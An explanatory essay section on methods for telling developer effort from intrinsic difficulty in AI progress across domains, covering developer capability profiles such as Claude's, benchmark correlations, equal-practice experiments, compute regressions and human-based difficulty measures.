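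## Comparing developers with one another

When a developer turns to a neglected domain, its models also improve for other reasons, so it is hard to tell how much the new effort contributed. Comparing several developers on the same date avoids part of this problem. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all face the same mathematics and programming languages, so if mathematics were harder for AI than programming, all three companies' models should do worse at it by similar amounts. If one company's models are relatively strong at programming and another's at mathematics, difficulty alone can't explain the difference.

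### A developer's level and its profile

Some developers have better models overall, and a comparison of their strengths has to allow for that. A simple way is to divide each score into parts:

score = overall average + developer level + domain level + remainder

The developer level is how far a developer's average is above or below the overall average, and the domain level is the same measure for a domain. The remainder is whatever these two levels don't explain. A developer's capability profile is the set of its remainders across all domains.

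The scores in this example are invented.

| | Programming | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 70 | 50 | 60 |
| Developer B | 54 | 46 | 50 |
| Average | 62 | 48 | 55 |

A's level is 60 − 55 = +5 and B's is −5. The level of programming is 62 − 55 = +7 and that of mathematics is −7. A's expected score in programming is 55 + 5 + 7 = 67. It scored 70, so its remainder is +3. In mathematics its expected score is 55 + 5 − 7 = 53. It scored 50, so its remainder is −3. B has the opposite remainders. A is still better than B at mathematics, but by only 4 points, compared with an average lead of 10.

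With two developers and two domains, the calculation shortens to

A's remainder in programming = ¼ × [(70 − 50) − (54 − 46)] = 3

If a harder mathematics test lowered each developer's score by 10 points, the two differences would become 30 and 18, and the remainder would still be 3.

The method assumes that difficulty lowers every developer's score by the same amount, which is seldom true of percentages near 0 or 100. Suppose developer A scores 95% on an easy programming test and 70% on a hard mathematics test, while developer B scores 85% and 40%. In percentage points, A seems to specialise in mathematics, with a remainder of +5. In log-odds, its remainder is only about 0.01. A is better at both, but its percentage-point lead is smaller on the easy test because scores there are close to 100%.

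### Lasting strengths on LM Arena

Raman and colleagues applied this method to LM Arena, whose ratings have no ceiling because they depend on the odds of winning a comparison. For each date, they took every developer's highest-rated model and calculated its remainders in eight categories. Several groups of developers had similar profiles.

| Developers | Relatively strong | Relatively weak |
|---|---|---|
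| OpenAI and Anthropic | Following instructions, long requests | English-language prompts |
| Google and Meta | Creative writing, long conversations | Coding, mathematics |
| IBM and Microsoft | Mathematics | Creative writing, long conversations |
| NVIDIA and Amazon | Coding, English-language prompts | Creative writing |

The table shows each developer's strengths and weaknesses relative to its own overall level. Google's models are relatively weak at mathematics in this table, although Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad. The Arena also measures which answers its users prefer, not whether a model can prove a hard theorem.

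A profile that lasts across several models is better evidence of a developer's priorities than a single result, because individual models vary widely. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) analysed why some language models perform better than others, accounting for computing power and release period. Lasting differences between companies explained 14% to 34% of the variation in performance, while factors specific to individual models explained 32% to 47%. The paper measured overall performance, but chance probably affects profiles too.

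On the Arena, 29 of the 104 combinations of developer and category had a remainder with the same sign in every quarter. Anthropic, for example, was always below its expected rating in English, and Cohere was always above its own in creative writing. The data cover 11 calendar quarters. If each sign were an independent coin toss, the expected number of constant signs would be

104 × 2 × (½)¹¹ ≈ 0.1

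However, a developer's best model may stay the same for several quarters, so the signs aren't independent. If each developer had released only three truly different models in that time, chance alone would produce about 26 constant signs. The developers in the catch-up analysis changed their top model almost nine times on average, so chance is unlikely to explain all 29 constant signs. The other 75 combinations changed sign at least once, so most relative strengths did not last.

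Raman and colleagues also measured how specialised each developer was, using the size of its remainders taken together:

specialisation = √(r₁² + r₂² + … + r₈²)

On average, this rose and then fell, both among the 14 developers present in every quarter and among all developers. Overall levels also moved closer together, with the gap between the leading model and the tenth-ranked one shrinking by 53% between July 2024 and September 2026.

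The recent fall in specialisation fits the finding that developers improved most where they lagged. Developers may also have bought similar training tasks from the same suppliers. But the fall could also come from how the Arena collects ratings, because voters may find it harder to choose between two good answers as models improve. That would shrink every difference in the ratings, including the remainders.

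### Claude's profile

The best-known profile belongs to Anthropic's Claude models. Greg Burnham described it in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), which applies principal component analysis to benchmark scores. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for the most remaining variation.

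The largest component, which Burnham calls general capability, accounted for about half of the variation. Its main weights were all positive and fairly similar, from 0.30 for the science test GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4, so a model that ranks high on it tends to do well on most tests.

The next component was much smaller. Its weights were positive for tests in which a model acts as an agent, such as The Agent Company (0.42) and the computer-use tests OSUniverse (0.37) and OSWorld (0.35), and negative for the video test VideoMME (−0.35), the visual test VPCT (−0.28) and FrontierMath Tier 4 (−0.26). Burnham showed the list to a colleague, who recognised it as a description of Claude. The five models that scored highest on this component were all Claude models, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

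METR partly attributed the slow start of computer use to poor perception. If perception were the main obstacle, models that are weak at visual tests should also be weak at computer use, but Claude models did relatively well at computer use despite being relatively weak at vision. Perception may still matter, because understanding a video is different from reading a screen. Anthropic had also released a computer-use product early, and the October 2024 model that came with it scored highest of all on the Claude component.

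The statistical evidence for this component is weak. Burnham compared the components with those found in random data of the same shape, and the Claude component was only borderline significant. Many models also lacked scores on some tests, so he estimated the missing values from the five most similar models. If those were often other Claude models, the estimates may have made Claude models look more alike than they are.

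Zhu's newer analysis, *One Capability or Many?* (2026), used the same kind of test and found no separate group of abilities. It covered the scores of 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks, where a configuration is a model with a particular reasoning setting. A single component accounted for 79.4% of the variation, and no other was larger than random data would produce. But Zhu left the only benchmark with images out of the main analysis because too few models had a score on it, so the analysis couldn't detect a weakness in vision, which was a large part of the profile Burnham found.

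Zhu also predicted each model's score on a benchmark from its scores on the other 11. For four tests of professional work and tool use, the average of the other scores explained 77.1% of the variation, and three factors explained 80.8%. The additional factors also improved predictions for most of the other benchmarks. The improvement was small, and it disappeared when Zhu used methods based on decision trees, which fitted these data less well. Models therefore seem to have some distinct strengths that an average doesn't show, but the average captures most of the differences between them.

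Epoch AI tracks these strengths with separate indices for software engineering and mathematics. As Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains, they use the same curve as the general Epoch Capabilities Index:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. Epoch AI keeps D and α from the general index and recalculates C from the benchmarks in one domain. Suppose a mathematics benchmark has a difficulty (D) of 150 and a slope (α) of 0.1. A model with a general index of 155 should score about 62%. If it scores 73% instead, its mathematics index is 160, because that is the expected score for a model at 160.

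Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude scored above their general index in software and below it in mathematics. The software advantage remained in May 2026, but the mathematics gap had narrowed to less than 1 point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. These gaps somewhat understate how uneven the models are, because the general index includes the software and mathematics benchmarks.

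Soon afterwards, Claude overtook its main rival on a test that had contributed to Claude's reputation for weak mathematics. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on Tier 4, compared with about 75% for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored below 10% as recently as early 2026. Anthropic also claims that Fable 5 has exceptional vision, another former weakness, but the claim comes from a launch announcement, which is weaker evidence than an independent test.

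Anthropic's earlier lag in mathematics was evidently temporary. Other developers had done better with the methods of the time, so the difficulty of mathematics can't fully explain the lag. But Anthropic hasn't published how much effort it moved to mathematics, and Fable 5 was also a stronger model in general, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from a deliberate change of priorities.

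### One deep ability or many separate ones

The differences in profiles like Claude's are small compared with what models have in common. Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between benchmarks, which equal 1 when two tests rank models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs of tests from the same category, such as coding, and still 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

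These correlations give a rough breakdown of the variation in a typical test. If every test has a variance of 1 and the correlations hold for all pairs, then 0.68 of the variance is common to all tests, 0.79 − 0.68 = 0.11 is common only to tests in the same category, and 0.21 is specific to one test. By this estimate, what all tests have in common accounts for about six times as much variation as the categories do.

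Burnham offers two explanations for such a large common part. In what he calls the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can only improve a model by raising that ability, which makes it better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, each of which takes different work to improve. Customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay for all of that work at about the same time.

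AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played better than any person but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict the next word of ordinary web text, yet they beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

High correlations between benchmarks are consistent with both worlds. In the deep world, a model with more of the single ability ranks higher on every test. In the contingent world, a developer that doubles its budget can buy more training tasks in mathematics, coding and law, so its next model also ranks higher on every test. Scores on different tests also rise together over time if all developers add new kinds of task every year.

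Much of the common factor reflects when models were released. Epoch AI points out that the models in METR's tests range from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any two tests would rank models released that far apart in the same order. In Zhu's data, release date explained about half of the variation in the common factor.

Removing the effect of time makes the common factor smaller but doesn't eliminate it. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, compared 19 models on five benchmarks and subtracted each benchmark's steady rise over time. The largest component then explained 77% of the variation, down from 90%. Zhu made a similar adjustment using a different measure of the common factor, and its share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the uncertainty was large enough that the true change could have been zero. Even among models from the same period, a common factor doesn't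 prove that there is a single underlying ability, since some developers could fund more work in every domain than others.

Psychologists have long had a similar dispute. In 1904, Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed that a general intelligence explains this. Godfrey Thomson replied that the tests could correlate without one, because each test draws on many small abilities and shares some of them with other tests. According to Krakauer, the correlation is well established, but its cause is still open to debate.

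After removing the largest component from the five benchmarks, Krakauer also found that scores on seven of the ten pairs of tests were negatively correlated, which he interprets as specialisation beneath the general factor. But most of this follows from the arithmetic. When five tests have nearly equal weights, removing the component is much like subtracting each model's average, so each model's remaining scores have to add up to about zero. The average correlation has to be close to −1/(5 − 1) = −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24. The positive correlations that remained are more informative. Competition mathematics was still correlated with difficult science questions (0.59), and simple arithmetic problems with short programming tasks (0.53), although 19 models are too few to be confident of either.

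Lasting profiles provide some evidence against a purely deep world. Suppose A puts 4 units of effort into programming and 1 into mathematics, while B does the opposite. Each unit again brings one point in its own domain and τ points in the other. A then gains 3(1 − τ) points more in programming than in mathematics, and B gains 3(1 − τ) fewer. A's remainder in programming is

¼ × [3(1 − τ) + 3(1 − τ)] = 1.5 × (1 − τ)

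Without transfer, the remainder is 1.5 points. At τ = 0.9 it is 0.15. In a purely deep world, where τ = 1, it is zero however differently the developers divide their effort. A lasting remainder therefore suggests that at least some abilities are separate. A small remainder is harder to interpret, because it could mean that developers have similar priorities or that strong transfer has reduced the effect of different ones.

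Anthropic focused on coding agents, and its Claude models at the time were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Burnham considers this a little evidence for the contingent world. He thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training tasks may be stronger evidence. But developers might buy such tasks even if training on them also improved a model's other skills.

He suggests testing models on unusual tasks that weren't in their training data. If scores on such a test rose with general capability, that would support the deep explanation. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual. Tests on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which could make unusual tasks seem less related to general capability than they are. The puzzle game *Starburst* comes close to what he describes, and scores on it rose with newer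 models, but Anthropic's models improved later than its rivals'.

### Inherited strengths and shared effort

A developer's lasting profile doesn't have to reflect its current priorities. OpenAI included chess games in GPT-4's training data, which may have given its models an advantage in chess for as long as it reused the data, even if nobody at the company was still working on chess. Developers also reuse training environments and keep staff who know a domain well, so Claude's advantage in software could come partly from work Anthropic did years ago. As in the contest model, an early advantage can also lead a developer to keep investing where it is already strong, so inherited strengths and current priorities often coincide.

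Some of the remaining differences between developers may exist only in benchmark scores. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively than other developers. If they do so mainly in coding and mathematics, where well-known benchmarks are common, their models will appear to specialise in these domains even if customers notice little difference.

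The comparison also can't measure effort that all developers share. In the example at the start, suppose both developers buy thousands of programming tasks and gain 10 points each. A now scores 80 in programming and B scores 64. The level of programming rises from +7 to +12, but every remainder stays the same. A new training method that made programming easier, and that both developers adopted without extra effort, could have produced the same scores.

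The same problem affects one of Raman and colleagues' findings. They compared the profiles of every pair of developers with cosine similarity and found an average of −0.048, compared with −0.051 when they randomly shuffled the developers within each category. They interpret this as little evidence of an industry-wide profile. But they had already subtracted the domain level, which includes any strength that all developers share, so the similarities could hardly have revealed such a strength, even if every developer had moved most of its staff to coding.

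The domain levels can't fill this gap either. Arena ratings in each category have an arbitrary starting point, so a higher average in coding than in creative writing doesn't mean that models are better at coding. The domain indices can't fill it because Epoch AI scales them to the general index.

Comparing developers can show that effort or expertise matters within a domain, but not how much of the gap between two domains comes from difficulty. In METR's study, even the leading models were far weaker at computer use than at software, so most of that gap is shared across developers. It would look the same whether computer use was harder to improve or every developer had started on it late.

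## Methods for separating effort from difficulty

To find out why every developer's models lag in the same domain, a researcher has to vary the effort put into that domain, find a time when that effort changed, or measure the domain's difficulty without relying on AI scores.

### Equal preparation

A pupil who knows a subject may still do badly on a multiple-choice exam if she has never seen one before. An examiner can remove this disadvantage by first letting every pupil practise on the same past papers. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) took the same approach with 56 base models of 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Base models have finished pre-training but not post-training.

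The researchers divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023. From about that time, technical reports begin to mention practices such as mixing question-and-answer data into pre-training. The whole industry was moving in the same direction, so this is an example of shared effort. To compare models that had used the same amount of computing power, the researchers fitted the equation

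A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where A is a model's accuracy, C the computing power used in pre-training, c the level below which models only guess, and r the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computing power.

Every model was then trained on the same practice questions before each test. For MMLU, a general-knowledge test, these were about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests. For GSM8k, a school arithmetic test, they were about 600,000 mathematics problems. The table gives the newer models' lead in percentage points.

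| Test | Lead before practice | Remaining difference, in either direction |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8k | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science), as multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag (common sense), as multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |

None of the remaining differences is statistically significant. The researchers also created such a lead on purpose by giving practice to copies of the older models, which then beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8k. Giving both groups further practice removed this lead too.

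On MMLU, the newer models had mainly become better at multiple choice. Their lead disappeared when the researchers stopped listing the four options and instead checked which answer each model gave the highest probability. ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag normally use this method, and newer models had no clear lead on them until the researchers rewrote the questions as multiple choice. The GSM8k result is harder to interpret, because 600,000 mathematics problems can teach a model some mathematics as well as the test format. If so, practice produced a real skill, which the older models lacked because they had too little training.

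The method assumes that training on the task eventually stops helping and that every model received enough of it to reach that point. Otherwise, models that had trained on the task before the experiment would still be ahead. The older models did catch up, which is some evidence that they received enough training.

*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) extended the experiment to 61 models and 24 benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, science and medicine. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks ranked about 76% of model pairs in the same order before practice and 88% afterwards. The largest statistical component accounted for 70% of the variation in scores before practice and 86% afterwards. Unequal preparation therefore explained much of what had looked like the particular strengths of individual models.

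However, Zhang and colleagues left out six benchmarks that gave strange results during training, such as more than a fifth of the models not improving. Tasks on which models don't improve with practice are the best candidates for intrinsic difficulty, so leaving them out may make practice look more effective than it is. The largest models in the study had only 14 billion parameters.

The choice of practice material also affects scores. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) trained one model on samples from four sets of worked solutions, and its accuracy on a mathematics test varied by over 16% depending on the set. Their alternative needs no training set. The model first practises on a single question with a known answer, which teaches it the format. It then answers the benchmark's own questions many times, and reinforcement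 learning rewards the answers that agree with the majority.

Wang and Heckel applied this to a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and to versions of it that other researchers had trained further. In the original papers, those versions scored an average of 27 points higher than the original model. After equal practice, the lead almost disappeared, although part of the 27 points may have come from differences in how each group ran the test. One version, trained to imitate the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, kept its advantage, which suggests that some training adds more than familiarity with the task.

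Their medical result is closer to a test of a neglected domain. On a benchmark in which models diagnose patients from their histories and test results, base models did poorly at first but reached accuracy comparable to doctors' after practice, so the low scores had reflected unfamiliarity with the task. This method can't settle the hardest cases, because if a model hardly ever gives a sensible answer, the majority answer is unreliable and the practice fails.

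A researcher could compare two domains by giving the same models practice in both until their scores stopped rising. If a gap of 40 points between the domains shrank to 10, missing practice would account for 30 points. The other 10 would come from a harder test or from something practice can't supply, such as good vision. Outsiders can seldom do this with the leading commercial models, because some companies don't easily allow customers to train them. They can instead tailor the prompt to each model, though this is a weaker substitute. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) tests whether doing so changes which of five leading models from 2024 is best for a task.

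### Equal budgets

Equal preparation reveals how much of a gap practice can close, but not what the practice costs. Intrinsic difficulty is about the return on effort, so the most direct test is to take one model, make several copies, spend the same amount on training each copy in a different domain and calculate

yield = (log-odds of success after − log-odds before) / budget

Comparisons of domains at equal spending can differ from comparisons at equal numbers of tasks. At the prices reported earlier, $1 million buys 5,000 simple tasks at $200 each but only 500 tasks at $2,000 each. At equal spending, a domain with expensive tasks therefore looks hard even if the model learns quickly from each one. Comparing equal numbers of tasks removes the effect of price. A developer choosing where to spend needs the equal-spending comparison, while a researcher who wants to know whether cheaper tasks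 would solve the problem needs both.

Log-odds are not necessarily comparable between domains either. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) uses a different unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which is how much extra pre-training would have had the same effect as an improvement. It estimates this by comparing an improved small model with a larger model that lacks the improvement. These invented results show that the two units can lead to different conclusions.

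| | Domain A | Domain B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in log-odds from $1 million of practice | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Gain in log-odds from ten times the pre-training | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Extra pre-training with the same effect as the practice | 10 times | 100 times |

Domain A is easier by the first measure. The practice was worth far more in domain B by the last measure, but only because larger models barely improve there. The compute-equivalent gain compares targeted work with general scaling, which is useful to a developer but doesn't measure difficulty. According to the 2023 paper, its estimates are also less reliable when the two models belong to different families, as in two of its 13 cases, and too high when developers didn't divide computing power well between model size and data.

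Even in a perfect experiment, earlier effort would make some domains look easier than they are. If the starting model has already been trained on a lot of code, a small budget for further training will bring out skills that came from earlier data collection. The cross-domain training experiments described earlier showed a similar pattern. A researcher could avoid this by starting with an untrained model, as Karvonen did in chess, but a small model with no other training can't learn most office work.

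Zhang and colleagues came close to an equal-budget experiment by training every model on 24 tasks with the same procedure. But the number of training examples ranged from about a thousand to 50,000 per task, and they mainly report rankings, not the gain per example. Anyone repeating the work could use the same number of examples for each task and record scores at several points during training, because a domain that improves quickly at first may also be the first to stop improving.

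### Before-and-after comparisons

Outsiders can't run a leading developer's training experiments, but they can observe what happens when the developer shifts effort between domains. They can use the calculation proposed earlier for Python and Go to compare a domain where effort changed with a similar one where it stayed the same. The monthly gains in this example are invented.

| | Points gained per month before | Points gained per month after | Change |
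|---|---|---|---|
| Redirected domain | 1 | 4 | +3 |
| Comparison domain | 1 | 2 | +1 |

The estimated effect of redirecting effort is

(4 − 1) − (2 − 1) = 2 points a month

The calculation uses the comparison domain to estimate what would have happened without the extra effort. It assumes that gains in the redirected domain would also have risen by 1, perhaps because models were getting larger.

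That assumption fails if developers moved because the domain had just become easier. A new training method might have raised the domain's monthly gain to 3 points with no extra effort. In that case, the move added only 1 point, and the estimate is twice the true effect.

Spillover causes the opposite error, making the estimate too low. If the comparison domain sped up only because skills from the redirected domain carried over to it, both domains would have stayed at 1 point a month without the redirection, and the true effect is 3 points. Developers may also have taken staff from the comparison domain, which would make the estimate too high. If that domain would have reached 2.5 points a month with those people, the true effect is 1.5 points.

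These errors can cancel out. If a new method added 1 point in the redirected domain, and the comparison domain's extra point was all spillover, the estimate of 2 would be correct by accident. A plausible result is therefore no evidence that the assumptions hold. Researchers can check several earlier months, because gains that were already accelerating before the move suggest that developers were following progress. They can also use several comparison domains. A domain that shares few skills with the redirected one is less exposed to spillover, but it is also a poorer guide to what would have happened without the move.

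The best way to separate effort from difficulty is to study a change in effort unrelated to expected progress, such as the Royal Agricultural Society's fixed rotation of prizes. Some accidents in the AI industry might provide such a change. Meta, for example, reportedly paused its contracts with the data supplier Mercor after a data theft, not because training had stopped working. If a researcher knew which domains those contracts covered and how long the pause lasted, slower progress in those domains at Meta than at other developers would be good evidence that effort mattered. A developer could run a better test by choosing two similar domains and randomly selecting one to get new tasks six months earlier.

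The estimate still measures the effect of one change in effort, not difficulty. To compare difficulty across domains, the researcher has to divide the estimate by the extra spending, which gives the yield. If the 2 points a month cost an extra $10 million a month, the yield is 0.2 points per million dollars. If a similar change in another domain yielded 0.05 points per million dollars, that domain was four times as hard to improve, as long as a point means the same in both.

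Researchers can also use a benchmark's release date, instead of a redirection of developers' effort, to help separate effort from difficulty. *Task Contamination* (2023) tested 12 models on datasets released before and after January 2021. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cite it among research showing that models often do better on datasets that were already public when the models were trained. Splitting datasets by date alone can't rule out that the later ones were harder.

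*OpenGameEval* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks in a game engine, comes closer to the full calculation. It has 46 tasks from October 2025 and 38 from April 2026, and only the April tasks have public reference solutions. For nine pairs of older and newer models, the paper compares the newer model's gains on the two sets. If developers had trained on the benchmark's prompts and checks, newer models should have gained more on the October tasks, which had been public longer. The paper finds no such difference, but its margin of error is wide. The April tasks' published solutions could also have helped newer models, hiding an effect of the October tasks' longer exposure.

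### Regression on computing power

Part of the progress in any domain comes from larger training runs that developers don't aim at that domain in particular. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* separates this part from the rest with data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It uses their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and fits

log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(computing power) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

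The period effect is the improvement that all developers shared at a given amount of computing power. It was 0.69 for models from mid-2024 to early 2025, compared with those from late 2022 to September 2023. Dividing by 0.79 converts it into computing power:

10^(0.69 / 0.79) ≈ 7.5

A model from the later period performed as well as an earlier model that had 7.5 times as much computing power. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, the figure was 11 times. The paper suggests that some developers may have targeted mathematics, which would explain the difference. Better methods that happened to suit mathematics, or a different mix of models, would also explain it, so the difference is weak evidence that developers put more effort into mathematics.

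The period effect combines better methods with any extra practice that the whole industry gave its models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* calls it shared algorithmic progress, but the equal-preparation experiments suggest that this label may overstate the progress. On MMLU, newer models had no lead at a given amount of computing power after all models received equal practice. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report that the problem extends to other benchmarks, and they examined both MMLU-Pro and MATH Level 5. Some of the 7.5-fold improvement may therefore come from practice at answering this kind of question. Rerunning the regression after equal practice would show how much.

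The size of the effect also depends on which models the regression includes. Applying the same conversion to the paper's separate results for ten major developers gives about 1.7 for their smaller models and 51 for their larger ones. The figure of 7.5 is an average over very different groups and shouldn't be applied to the most advanced models.

At the top of the ranking, computing power mattered most. Between Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the log-odds of success rose by 2.5. Computing power grew about 5,000-fold, which by itself predicts a rise of 2.9, but GPT-4.5 was less efficient than OpenAI's other models, which offset some of the gain. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4.5's computing power, so the paper relies on an outside estimate. Without such estimates, the best model is DeepSeek V3 and the contribution of computing power falls to 1.5, still the largest of the four.

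This doesn't show that effort in particular domains hardly mattered, because the regression has no measure of what developers spent on mathematics or coding. Most of the models are further-trained versions of 211 base models, and the data often record only the base model's computing power. If a team trains its version on thousands of extra mathematics problems, the benefit appears in the remainder, as if the model were unusually efficient. The spread of the remainder is consistent with this. On MMLU-Pro, a developer's models at the 90th percentile used computing power 41 times as efficiently as its models at the 10th, and on MATH Level 5 the ratio was 186.

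The paper also leaves out models trained to reason in steps, because it had no measure of the computing power they use while answering. Its results therefore miss much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding. A better version would add each developer's spending in the domain to the equation, but that again requires records that developers keep private.

Including computing power helps even researchers who are interested only in developers' strengths. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, shows that when a statistical analysis of benchmark scores omits model size, its main factor largely measures size. The large general factor in benchmark scores may therefore partly reflect how big the models are. Kearns's alternative, which lets size influence several separate abilities, predicted scores on new benchmarks better than an existing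 method did.

### Difficulty measured on people

All of these designs compare AI scores, which already reflect what developers worked on. Ho and colleagues estimated the difficulty of 38 benchmarks from 1,324 scores of 179 AI models. If every developer neglects a domain, all the models will do badly on its benchmark and the method will rate it as difficult. Using that rating to explain the low scores would be circular, because the rating was calculated from those scores.

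The difficulty of a new benchmark is also hard to estimate while all its scores are low. Ho and colleagues use the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the log-odds of a score equal steepness × (capability − difficulty). If a model with a capability of 2 scores 2%, the log-odds are about −3.9. This fits either a difficulty of 5.9 with a steepness of 1 or a difficulty of about 4 with a steepness of 2, and only higher scores can show which is right. For this reason, Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high.

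Human performance provides a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on AI developers. A researcher gives people tasks from two domains, records how long they take or how often they succeed, and compares AI results on tasks that people find equally hard. Suppose an AI completes 80% of one-hour programming tasks but only 20% of one-hour office tasks. Task length can't explain the gap, because both sets take people an hour. METR's time horizons are the best-known application of this method.

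The scale assumes that tasks equally hard for people would be equally hard for AI if developers had put equal effort into them, but there are good reasons to doubt this. Children learn to recognise objects and move through a room without anyone counting it as training, while a language model reads more text than a person could in many lifetimes. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data and found that difficulty for people and difficulty for AI diverge even within software tasks.

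The time a person needs for a task also depends on the effort they have already put into training. A lawyer may be able to review a contract in an hour because she spent years learning how, while someone without her training might need a week or fail completely. If the people in one domain are better trained than those in the other, measuring difficulty by human time will make their tasks look easier.

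AI may do badly at a task that people find easy because developers neglected it or because current methods suit it poorly. Later progress can help show which explanation is right. Most people can solve the ARC-AGI puzzles, and leading AI systems soon learned to solve most of them too, so whatever had held the systems back was temporary.

### Difficulty at a particular date

A domain's measured difficulty can fall considerably without any change in its tasks. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested older models on MMLU, a model needed about 1.3 × 10²² arithmetic operations of pre-training to do better than guessing. After further training on 64,000 practice examples, a model needed only 5.6 × 10²⁰ operations of pre-training, about 23 times fewer. Difficulty measured by the pre-training required therefore depends heavily on how well the models are prepared for the test.

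The main cause of a gap between two domains can change from difficulty to lack of effort even when the effort in each domain stays the same. Suppose developers put 10 units of effort into programming and 5 into computer use each year. In the first year, a unit of effort adds 4 points in programming and 1 in computer use, so programming gains 40 points and computer use gains 5. Doubling the effort on computer use would have closed only 5 points of the 35-point gap. By the second year, coding agents can build practice websites, and a unit of effort on computer use adds 3 points. Programming still gains 40 points, but computer use now gains 15, and doubling the effort on it would close 15 points of the 25-point gap. A researcher would attribute most of the gap to difficulty in the first year and to lack of effort in the second.

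Any estimate of how much effort and difficulty each contribute to a gap in AI progress between domains needs a date. The split depends on the methods available at the time and can change as methods improve.

| Design | What it can identify | What it cannot identify |
|---|---|---|
| Equal preparation | How much of a gap disappears with enough practice, including practice the whole industry gave its newer models | What the practice costs, or why a gap remains |
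| Equal budgets | The gain per unit of effort in each domain, for one starting model and one training method | How much earlier effort is already in the starting model, or the yield for larger models and better methods |
| Before-and-after comparison | The effect of a particular change in effort, if its timing was unrelated to expected progress and spillover was small | Difficulty, unless the researcher also knows what the change cost |
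| Regression on computing power | How much progress goes with larger training runs, and how much is left for other causes | Whether shared progress came from better methods or from more practice |
| Difficulty measured on people | Whether one domain's test simply contains tasks that people find harder | Whether a remaining gap comes from neglect or from obstacles specific to AI |
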